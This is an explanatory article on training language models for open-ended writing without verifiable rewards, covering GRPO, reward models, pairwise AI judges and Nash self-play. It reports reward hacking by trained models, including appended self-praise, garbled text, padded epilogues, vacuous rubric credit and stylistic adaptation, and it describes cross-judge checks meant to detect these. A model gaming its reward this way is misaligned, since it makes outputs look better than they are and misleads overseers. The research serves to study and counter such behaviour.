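# Training language models without verifiable rewards: peer-judged and self-play signals for open-ended output quality

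## What is missing when no answer can be checked?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can score an output by checking it against a known answer or a test. Such a score is called a *verifiable reward*. Much of what people want from language models, such as summaries, stories and advice, cannot be checked this way. Writing these is an *open-ended task*, meaning one with many acceptable outputs and no answer key. To score outputs on such tasks, researchers have tried using human preferences, other models, the model's own judgments of its work, and games that copies of a model play against each other.

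*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. Whatever working the model uses, a program can extract the final number from the response and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the model is asked for a one-page summary of a long report, a program can count the summary's words or measure how many of them also occur in a summary written by a person. But it can't tell whether someone who reads only the summary will have an accurate understanding of the report, which is the summary's purpose.

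### How training changes the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every possible output. The model being trained is called the *policy*. In each round of training, the policy generates a group of outputs, called *rollouts*, for one prompt. Each rollout gets a reward, and the procedure converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how far above or below a baseline each rollout scored. It then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round samples from the updated model.

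The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which uses the group's own average. For n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

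where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Say the policy answers the prime-number question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

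The same arithmetic applies to four summaries marked out of ten. Marks of 7, 5, 4 and 4 become advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Suppose the marker favours bullet points and gives the last summary 7 instead of 4 because it has some. The advantages become +0.96, −0.58, −1.35 and +0.96. Training now reinforces the bulleted summary as strongly as the best one. It also discourages the second summary, which it would have left alone before, even though that summary's mark hasn't changed. Small errors can matter as much as large ones, because the formula divides by the spread of the marks. Marks of 7.1, 7, 7 and 7 give the same advantages as one right answer among three wrong ones. Some later variants of GRPO omit this division.

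Two restraints keep the update from going too far. GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability at sampling time and clips this ratio to a narrow band. With a band of 20%, a token in a good rollout gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely. The other restraint is a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives output y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the frozen copy's probability for the same output. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the frozen copy would rarely write.

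According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty because a correctness check is hard to exploit and the model benefits from exploring. They can't assume that a softer reward is as hard to exploit. GRPO accepts any reward, and in *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced it, a trained model scored groups of 64 outputs per question. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

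### An objective with no checker

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, write the verifiable case as a single objective:

maximise E[V(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt, y is an output the policy samples for it, and V is a checker that returns 1 or 0. E is the average over prompts and outputs, so the objective is the share of answers that pass. For the four answers above, it is one quarter. V takes very little compute to run and returns the same result for a given answer however many outputs the policy samples.

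For an open-ended task, the objective would be E[Q(x, y)], where Q is the quality of the output. This notation assumes that there is a single quality function. Nobody can compute Q. People observe it indirectly, when they read two summaries and find one better, and even then they disagree. Training still needs a numerical reward, so researchers replace V with an approximate evaluator. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy then inherits the evaluator's biases and can't improve past its competence, and that running the evaluator on every rollout takes compute.

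The most direct substitute is to have a person read two outputs and pick the better one. Lambert estimates that one such judgment in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. One reinforcement learning run can use a million rollouts, so people can't score them all.

Developers can extend human judgments by training a *reward model* to predict a set of human choices, then letting it score new outputs by itself. This adds a source of error, because the model has seen a limited number of comparisons, on a limited range of texts, and may have learned the wrong lesson from them. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, warn that such models often learn stylistic rules of thumb instead of quality.

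An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to score an output or choose between two. It needs no human choices for the task at hand, and a judgment costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Exchanging noise for bias is awkward in reinforcement learning because random errors largely cancel over thousands of rollouts, whereas a bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

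Developers can narrow the judge's task with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. One of Lambert's examples has ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The first, that the response includes exactly five distinct artifacts, is close to something a program could check. Another, that the language is engaging and stimulates curiosity, still depends on the judge's taste. A person or model also has to write a rubric for every prompt, and responses get no reward for qualities the rubric omits.

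### The 2020 summarisation study

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The usual automatic score for summaries at the time was ROUGE, which a program computes by counting the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. When human labellers compared summaries from ordinary supervised models, ROUGE matched their preference about 57% of the time. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than a coin toss.

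The team collected 64,832 human comparisons and trained a reward model r on them with the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If one summary scores two points higher than the other, the predicted probability that a person will choose it is 88%, and the loss is small if the person did choose it. Stiennon and colleagues then used PPO to train a policy to maximize the score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised model it started from. They added the penalty partly to keep the policy's summaries similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

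To get human data of this quality, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and talked to them in video calls, according to its own account of the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, which suggests how imprecise Q is even for a two-sentence summary.

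People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. A 6.7-billion-parameter version reached about 70%. Length explained part of that result, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies drifted towards the longest the task allowed. With length held equal, the 70% fell to about 65%, so most of the advantage over the posters' summaries remained.

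OpenAI then deliberately optimised harder, training a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the predicted scores stopped matching people's preferences and eventually became anti-correlated with them. One heavily optimised summary, of a post by a man wondering whether he was too old for gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". OpenAI found that the best samples had a predicted reward about equal to that of the top 1% of reference summaries. Beyond that point, the reward model was scoring text unlike nearly anything the labellers had compared.

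This is *over-optimisation* of a proxy. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but that measure doesn't quite match the intended goal.

### What followed

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly rebuilt the pipeline with a different family of models and again found that the gains grew with model size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the decline by replacing the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and training smaller proxies to imitate it. The experimenters treated the gold model's score as the true score, so they could measure it at any point in training. Larger policies did better overall but over-optimised by about as much as smaller ones. At a given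 distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. Lambert argues in his book that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, so the question isn't settled, but the 2022 result is a reason not to count on the penalty to do more than slow the drift from the starting model.

In reinforcement learning, the gold score rises and then declines according to R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of its training data. The decline begins when the βd log d term starts to grow faster than the αd term. This formula peaks at log d = α/β − 1, using natural logarithms, and the score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

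Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits them well, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the law, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation.

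All three sets of curves describe a gap between one model and another, so the constants may not apply to human readers. The rise and fall also occurs with people, since it appeared in the 2020 study, which used human judges.

### Reward hacking and stylistic adaptation

*Reward hacking* means raising the training reward without doing the intended task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it as a sum:

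judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while the true reward stays flat or falls. Since nobody observes the true reward, a rise in the total reward can look like real improvement.

A model can hack its reward by ending a story with praise for it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes reward models that favour responses with self-justification or praise added after the creative text. In a model trained against an ordinary scoring reward model, the average length of these additions was 22% of the average response length, compared with 10% in a model with supervised training only. Other hacks appear as training continues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds a penalty to the reward whenever a new hack appears. Its list for creative writing includes garbled text fragments at step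 15, stories of more than 2,500 words with repeated epilogues at step 45, and sentimental endings that restate the theme at step 50.

Rubrics don't stop this. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high mark on a criterion to empty assurances or generic safety advice that contain none of the content the criterion asks for. Removing the undeserved credit can reverse the sign of a GRPO advantage, as in the earlier bullet-point example, but here in real training data. Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can mislead. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of strong AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to its starting point on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the judges preferred the starting point on 78.4%. The judgments made without the rubric aren't ground truth either,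 but noise is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

Researchers also usually catch reward hacking in progress by comparing judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family re-score the policy's outputs every 20 training steps, and treats a widening gap between the two judges' scores as a warning sign. A fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap widen. However, the method can miss hacking when both judges reward the same superficial feature, because their scores rise together.

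*Stylistic adaptation* falls in that blind spot. It is a change in surface features, such as length, layout or tone, that makes a judge prefer an answer without making it more useful to the reader. For example, a model might summarise a post in a paragraph that states four facts. After training, it states the same four facts as bullet points under a heading, and the judge prefers the new version. Unlike a story that praises itself, the tidier summary looks like an improvement, and sometimes it is one, because the layout can help a hurried reader find a fact. The longer summaries of 2020 were ambiguous in the same way, because extra words can add content, and labellers rated those summaries higher for coverage of the original post. A higher win rate (the share of comparisons that a model wins) is not enough to show whether the answers have become more useful or only more appealing to the judge.

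Training on open-ended tasks raises two questions. Where can a signal come from if no program can supply one? And does a model that scores higher on that signal also write better?

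## How can comparisons between outputs serve as a reward?

Someone who can't say whether a summary deserves six or seven out of ten can often say which of two summaries is better. Many methods for open-ended tasks therefore collect *pairwise comparisons*, which identify the better of two outputs without giving either an absolute score. However, GRPO needs a numerical reward for every rollout. Converting comparisons into rewards requires assumptions about the judge, and these matter most when the judge's choices contradict each other.

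### Comparing and scoring

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains a model on its own comparisons, treats it as widely recognised that people and language models compare outputs more reliably than they score them. A mark out of ten depends on what the judge thinks a seven means, which can vary between judges and between prompts. In a comparison, the judge can measure each output against the other. *MENLO* (2025) tested this on responses in 47 languages. Judges that saw two responses side by side were up to 18% more accurate at identifying the preferred one than judges that scored each response alone. The scoring judges remained less accurate even when they were given worked examples.

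*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how consistently AI judges rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges differ in which models they favour, and adding more prompts can't average that out, so a single judge's reliability has a ceiling. When nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of prompts. For the six current judges among them, it was between 0.80 and 0.93. With comparisons, the ceiling rose to 0.986. These figures are for ranking models over many prompts, so they don't show how reliable one comparison between two rollouts is.

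Judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked four open-weight judges again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. In another test, the researchers used pairs in which a program had confirmed that both answers followed every formatting instruction, and told the judges to assess nothing else. Judges scoring the answers separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges comparing them could declare a tie, but did so in 2% to 7%.

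These findings are compatible with Anand's. If all judges favor a confident tone, comparisons bring out that shared preference and the judges agree more. A low flip rate is also not enough to recommend scoring, because a judge that gave every answer a five would have a flip rate of zero.

Near-ties are common in training because one policy writes all the rollouts in a group. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of answers. The scores they gave differed by less than 0.4 points on average, on a ten-point scale. The models still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many near-tied questions they picked a different winner when the experimenters repeated the comparison.

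### From comparisons to numbers

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assigns each output y a hidden score r(y). The difference between two scores determines how often one output beats the other:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The reward model in the 2020 summarisation study was a Bradley-Terry model, and its loss used the same function σ. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an output that scores 0.85 higher than the other has a 70% probability. Chess ratings predict results from rating gaps in much the same way.

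Scoring a group of eight rollouts takes only eight evaluations of the fitted model. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the score gaps add up to 1.69, and A should beat C 84% of the time.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding five points to every score doesn't change the probability that one output beats another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a score measures how well an output does against the other outputs in the training data. When the policy starts to write differently, the old scores are still based on comparisons with those earlier outputs, and developers may have to refit the reward model.

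The *group win rate* does without a fitted score. The judge compares every rollout with every other rollout in its group, and the reward of rollout i is

Rᵢ = (number of rollouts that i beats) / (n − 1)

This is *Copeland counting*, named after a voting rule that elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. Ou and colleagues illustrate it with four outputs, which could be four summaries of one post:

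| Summary | Beats | Loses to | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D | 0.67 | +1 |
| B | C, D | A | 0.67 | +1 |
| C | D | A, B | 0.33 | −1 |
| D | A | B, C | 0.33 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so GRPO's formula turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. (The formula in *SERL* divides by all the comparisons in the group instead of each output's own three. This shrinks the rewards but leaves the advantages as they are.)

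The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Four rollouts need six comparisons, eight need 28, and the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath* would need 2,016. Ou and colleagues collect four judgments on each pair, so their groups of four need 24 judgments per prompt. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use groups of eight and suggest that larger groups could use a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, which pairs outputs with similar records. The number of comparisons would then grow roughly in proportion to n log n.

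Comparing every rollout with a single reference output requires fewer comparisons. *Writing-Zero* draws the reference at random from the group, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. These advantages depend on the draw: if A is the reference in the example, D gets +1 and B gets −1, although B has the better record. Over many draws, each summary's average advantage is twice its win rate minus one, which is +0.33 for A and B and −0.33 for C and D. One random reference therefore gives a noisier estimate of the same quantity.

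The reference can also come from outside the group, for example from the model as it was before training. But once the policy beats a fixed reference every time, all rewards are equal and all advantages are zero. The choice of reference can also affect the result. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models by their win rates against a common baseline and found that the order changed with the baseline.

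### What the average can't show

Each comparison produces one win and one loss. Comparing every pair in a group of n rollouts takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a rollout wins (n − 1)/2 of its n − 1 comparisons on average, and the group's average win rate is always one half.

If training improves all four summaries by the same amount, they still win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, so their rewards and advantages stay the same. The same is true if all four get worse together. A graph of the average reward stays flat at 0.5 throughout training.

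The constant average of one half doesn't impair the update, because GRPO subtracts the group average from any reward before using it. But it also doesn't show developers whether the policy is improving. Motwani and colleagues count this as an advantage because, unlike a win rate, an absolute score can climb without any gain in quality. A biased judge can still affect training, however. If the judge favors bullet points, bulleted summaries will keep winning within their groups until every summary has them, and the average will stay at one half throughout. To see whether the policy has improved or worsened, developers have to compare it with something outside the group, such as a saved earlier version.

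Relative rewards also produce a signal when there may be nothing to learn. If four summaries are equally good, equal marks would give them all an advantage of zero, but a forced comparison always has a winner. If small differences in style decide these near-ties, the policy learns that style. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also amplifies narrow leads, as it does with marks.

Even so, a win rate can improve the policy under conditions that Motwani and colleagues specify. Suppose the judge chooses between two rollouts from the current policy, so the average reward is always one half. For a small update, the change in average quality is proportional to how much better the judge's pick is, on average, than a rollout chosen at random. If two rollouts typically differ by 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, this gain is 0.2 × (0.7 −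 0.5) = 0.04. The gain is zero if the rollouts are equally good or the judge is guessing. If the judge tends to pick the worse one, the gain is negative and training lowers quality.

### Circular preferences

The judge's preferences in the table form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. A consistent order of preference would have given the four summaries 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. Totals of 2, 2, 1 and 1 are possible only when there is a cycle.

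No set of Bradley-Terry scores can describe a circle. Say A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A probability of 70% requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The three gaps are

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

and they cancel whatever the scores are, whereas the data require a total of 2.54. If the data cover all three pairs equally, the best fit gives every output the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison. If they contain many more comparisons of A with B, the fit puts A first, for no better reason than which pairs the developers happened to sample.

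Preferences can form a circle even when every judge is rational. Munos and colleagues describe three equally large groups of people comparing outputs A, B and C. Each group has one firm preference and no opinion on the other pairs. The first group prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. In the whole population, B beats A two thirds of the time, because the first group always picks B and so does half of everyone else. A beats C and C beats B equally often. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores A marginally highest, and a policy that maximises the score writes only A. If that group is slightly larger, the policy writes only B.

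A single language model can also produce circular preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may switch between several orderings, each internally consistent, and that the circles appear when researchers pool the samples.

Other circles are mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the outputs of three models were circular for 4% to 8% of instructions, and the rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. The literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also concludes that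 circles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them.

The rate of circular answers isn't a straightforward measure of a judge's quality. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when judges reasoned step by step before comparing outputs, they gave more circular answers but were also more accurate.

Circles also tend to disappear when judgments are averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, with each pair shown in both orders, and found no circles among the 20 models. A GRPO group's advantages come from a handful of judgments on one prompt, so they don't benefit from this averaging. Copeland counting still handles circles reasonably well. In a circle of three, every output wins once, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the inconsistent judgments.

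### The preference game

If no output beats all the others, it is unclear what training should aim for. Munos and colleagues define the goal through a game between two policies. Each policy writes an output for the same prompt, and the judge picks one. A policy's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its output, so the two payoffs always add up to one. The goal is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

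π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

Two players' policies form a *Nash equilibrium* when neither player can gain by switching to another policy. Both players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the 70% circle, a policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes A, B and C equally often can't be exploited like this. Against C, it wins 30% of the time with A, 70% with B and 50% with C, for an average of one half, and the same is true against A and B. The equal mix is therefore the equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is also the equilibrium for the three equally large groups of people. When one group shrinks slightly, the mix shifts slightly, whereas the reward-maximising policy can jump from one output to another.

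*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this solution the *minimax winner*, a term from voting theory. If a reward function explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises it. The game therefore gives a different answer only when no single reward function explains them all.

### How self-play seeks the equilibrium

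Nobody can test a policy against every possible opponent, but Swamy and colleagues prove that training it against itself is enough. Their argument uses *no-regret* algorithms, which choose repeatedly and, in the long run, do about as well on average as the best fixed choice would have done. If both players in a game like this one use such an algorithm, the average of each player's policies approaches an equilibrium. If they also use the same algorithm and start with the same policy, they stay identical, because the game is the same from either side and so they get the same feedback and make the same update. A single model playing against its current self can therefore replace the two players.

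In this form of *self-play*, an output's reward is its expected win rate against outputs from the current policy. The group win rate estimates this reward, so GRPO with Copeland counting already implements self-play in the preference game. However, the theorem does not cover GRPO's clipping or its division by the standard deviation.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, or SPPO, use a specific no-regret update:

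π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t | x))

Here t is the round and η is the step size. The sign ∝ means the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. Suppose the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, with the preferences from the 70% circle. Against this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B 45% and C 55%. With η = 1, C's probability rises from 25% to 26.3%, B's falls to 23.8%, and A's hardly moves. C gains because it beats A, the most common output. Once C is common, B will gain because it beats C, and then A will gain because it beats B.

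So the policy can keep circling the equal mix without settling there, and the theorem applies to the average of all its versions. Assuming the model can carry out each update exactly, Wu and colleagues show that this average's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Swamy and colleagues demonstrated this circling by training a simulated four-legged robot with a judge for which every direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. The robot kept sweeping out full circles during training and matched the expected solution only on average.

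The experiments all used simulated control and simple choice problems, with no language models. When some of the judge's choices were flipped at random, self-play without a reward model did noticeably worse than training with a learned one in some environments and about as well in others. A learned reward model averages over many comparisons, which removes some of the noise.

An average of policies is awkward for language models, because a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each prompt. Munos and colleagues avoid this by adding a KL penalty, with weight τ, that discourages each player from moving away from a reference policy. The new game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, which damps the circling. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest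 policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so developers can keep only the last version. A smaller τ keeps the new game closer to the original, but halving τ quadruples the bound. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every possible output, so it doesn't cover language models.

Munos and colleagues also tried neural-network versions on Reddit summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Plain self-play did no better than a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, winning 48.9% of comparisons against it. Against the same policy, the best blend won 59.8%, and a policy trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. Even against the starting model, that last policy won slightly less often than the others, at 94% compared with about 98%. The researchers hadn't tuned the methods separately, and they warn that the comparison with the reward model isn't a fair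 test because the two approaches learned from different judges.

SPPO makes further approximations to work at scale. It estimates win rates from a few sampled outputs and raises the probability of those that win more than half of their comparisons. In theory, the comparisons reflect the preferences of people in general, but Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, as the judge. *S-SPPO* (2026), a follow-up, also describes labelling winners and losers with an off-the-shelf model of this kind. SPPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4-Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. This result shows that the update is practical, but not that the model reached an equilibrium.

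Later theory has mostly refined the same game. *RSPO* (2025) writes most earlier self-play methods as one max-min problem with a common training loop. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from economics in which players usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. Because AI judges are inconsistent, *Back to Blackwell* (2026) has them compare outputs on several criteria separately instead of giving one overall verdict. It defines a solution that is robust to the worst-case opponent across those criteria and derives an algorithm, PROSPER, to find it.

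How much the game adds depends on how often preferences are circular. If a judge produces circles in 5% of cases, a single scale fits most of the data, and the two approaches should usually agree. Swamy and colleagues note that training with a reward model also resembles self-play if developers keep refitting the model on fresh outputs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from comparing the policy's current outputs with each other, even when preferences aren't circular.

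### What the guarantees assume about the judge

The proofs require that the preference between two outputs not depend on their order, so that P(y beats y′) = 1 − P(y′ beats y). Otherwise, the two players would not stay identical. AI judges violate this requirement. Anand found that a model wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first. Developers can correct for this by asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results, as Ou and colleagues do. According to Xu and colleagues, sensitivity to order is also a major cause of circular preferences, though not the only one.

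The proofs also require the judge to stay the same from round to round. Motwani and colleagues meet this condition by using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Ou and colleagues train the judge along with the policy, which changes the game during training, so the proofs do not apply.

Finally, the judge's comparisons must remain meaningful as the policy's outputs change during training. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty partly for this reason, as OpenAI did in 2020.

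The proofs don't require the judge to be right. For example, a judge that always picks the summary with bullet points, and flips a coin when both or neither have them, is symmetric and never changes. Self-play with this judge also has an equilibrium, in which every summary has bullet points.

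## Does training on comparisons produce better writing than training on scores?

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons but then scores each output alone. An AI judge can instead compare two outputs side by side whenever the policy needs a reward. *Writing-Zero*, a 2025 paper from Alibaba, tested both methods by training the same language model each way on creative writing. The comparison-trained model did better on Alibaba's own evaluation, but the score-trained model got the highest mark on a public benchmark, even though it had produced gibberish during training.

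### A judge that explains its choice

Alibaba's judge is a version of Qwen3-32B-Base. Its prompt lists four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The judge adds criteria specific to the request, which might include warmth and concrete memories for a farewell card to a pet. It then writes a critique of both responses, assigns the criteria weights that total 100%, and scores each response from 0 to 10. The policy's reward depends only on which response scores higher.

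People's recorded preferences between pairs of responses served as the answer key for training this judge, though judging writing otherwise has none. Alibaba had about 200,000 such preferences, 30,000 of them about writing. It first trained an ordinary (scalar) reward model on the full set. It then used this model to rescore the writing pairs and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred response scored high and well above the other. The new judge therefore learned mostly from pairs that were easy for the scalar model to rank.

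Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote example critiques for 1,000 of these pairs, judging each pair in both orders. It favoured the response shown first about 60% of the time. The team kept the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the human choice in both orders, and fine-tuned the judge on the 1,000 critiques of those pairs.

GRPO then trained the judge to predict the human choices. With S₁ as its score for the response that people preferred and S₂ as its score for the other, the reward was

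- −1 if S₁ < S₂
- 0 if S₁ = S₂
- (S₁ − S₂)/2 if S₁ leads by less than two points
- 1 if S₁ leads by two points or more

A correct verdict of 7.5 to 6.5 earned 0.5. The team also adjusted the training updates to correct for the order in which the judge saw the responses. If the judge chose the first response in 60 cases out of 100, a correct choice of the first response counted 0.8 times as much as usual and a correct choice of the second counted 1.2 times as much. After training, the judge chose the first response about half the time.

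Alibaba stopped this training early. The procedure discarded pairs on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all correct or all incorrect, since these produce no advantages. Eventually it was discarding more than 95% of pairs. The judge's accuracy hadn't clearly levelled off, so more training might have improved it.

### One output as the reference

The policy learns through Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which, as described earlier, compares each output with one drawn at random from its group, here of 16 outputs. BRPO uses the resulting +1 or −1 directly as the advantage, without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. The team considered using the best output from an earlier round as the reference, but an improving policy would soon beat it too easily.

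A random draw sometimes picks an unusually good or bad output, and then nearly all the others get the same advantage. BRPO discards the prompt from that batch if

|R₁ + … + R₁₆| / 16 > 0.6

where Rᵢ is the +1 or −1 of output i. With 13 wins and 3 losses, the sum is 10 and the ratio is 0.625, so the prompt goes. With 12 wins and 4 losses, the ratio is 0.5 and the prompt stays.

According to *Writing-Zero*, BRPO needs no normalisation because its advantages average zero in expectation. The reasoning is that the reference and any other output come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the better one. This works for the other 15 outputs if there are no ties. But under the published formula, a tie counts as −1, and so does the reference's comparison with itself. If a share t of the other 15 comparisons end in ties, the expected average is

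−(15t + 1) / 16

That is −0.06 without ties and −0.16 if one comparison in ten is a tie.

The filter can remove this offset. If the judge ranks all 16 outputs consistently and never declares a tie, any number of wins from 0 to 15 is equally likely. BRPO discards groups with at most 3 wins or at least 13, which are seven of the 16 possibilities, so it loses 44% of its groups. The remaining groups have 4 to 12 wins, with an average of 8, so their advantages average zero. If the judge is inconsistent or declares ties, the average advantage will usually stay a little below zero.

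A small constant offset should do little harm, because pushing down every sampled output equally roughly cancels out over many samples. Ties could matter more, because an output that resembles the others will tie more often and get −1 each time, so the rule slightly favours outputs that stand out. Exact ties may be rare, since the judge can use decimals. However, the team also tried taking two votes on each comparison and giving +1 only to an output that won both, so split votes counted as losses.

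### The two kinds of writer

Alibaba trained four writing models. Two started from Qwen3-32B-Base, without any supervised training on writing, and two from Writing-SFT, an in-house model that already had such training. In each pair, one model learned from the comparing judge through BRPO and the other from the scalar reward model through GRPO.

The team evaluated them on WritingBench, a public benchmark in which an AI judge scores responses to writing requests from six domains, such as law, education and literature. The team also used Alibaba's own evaluator, another scalar reward model, to score responses to 211 requests from users.

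| Model | Reward used in training | WritingBench | Alibaba's evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained from Qwen3-32B-Base | Scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero, trained from Qwen3-32B-Base | Comparisons | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-SFT | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
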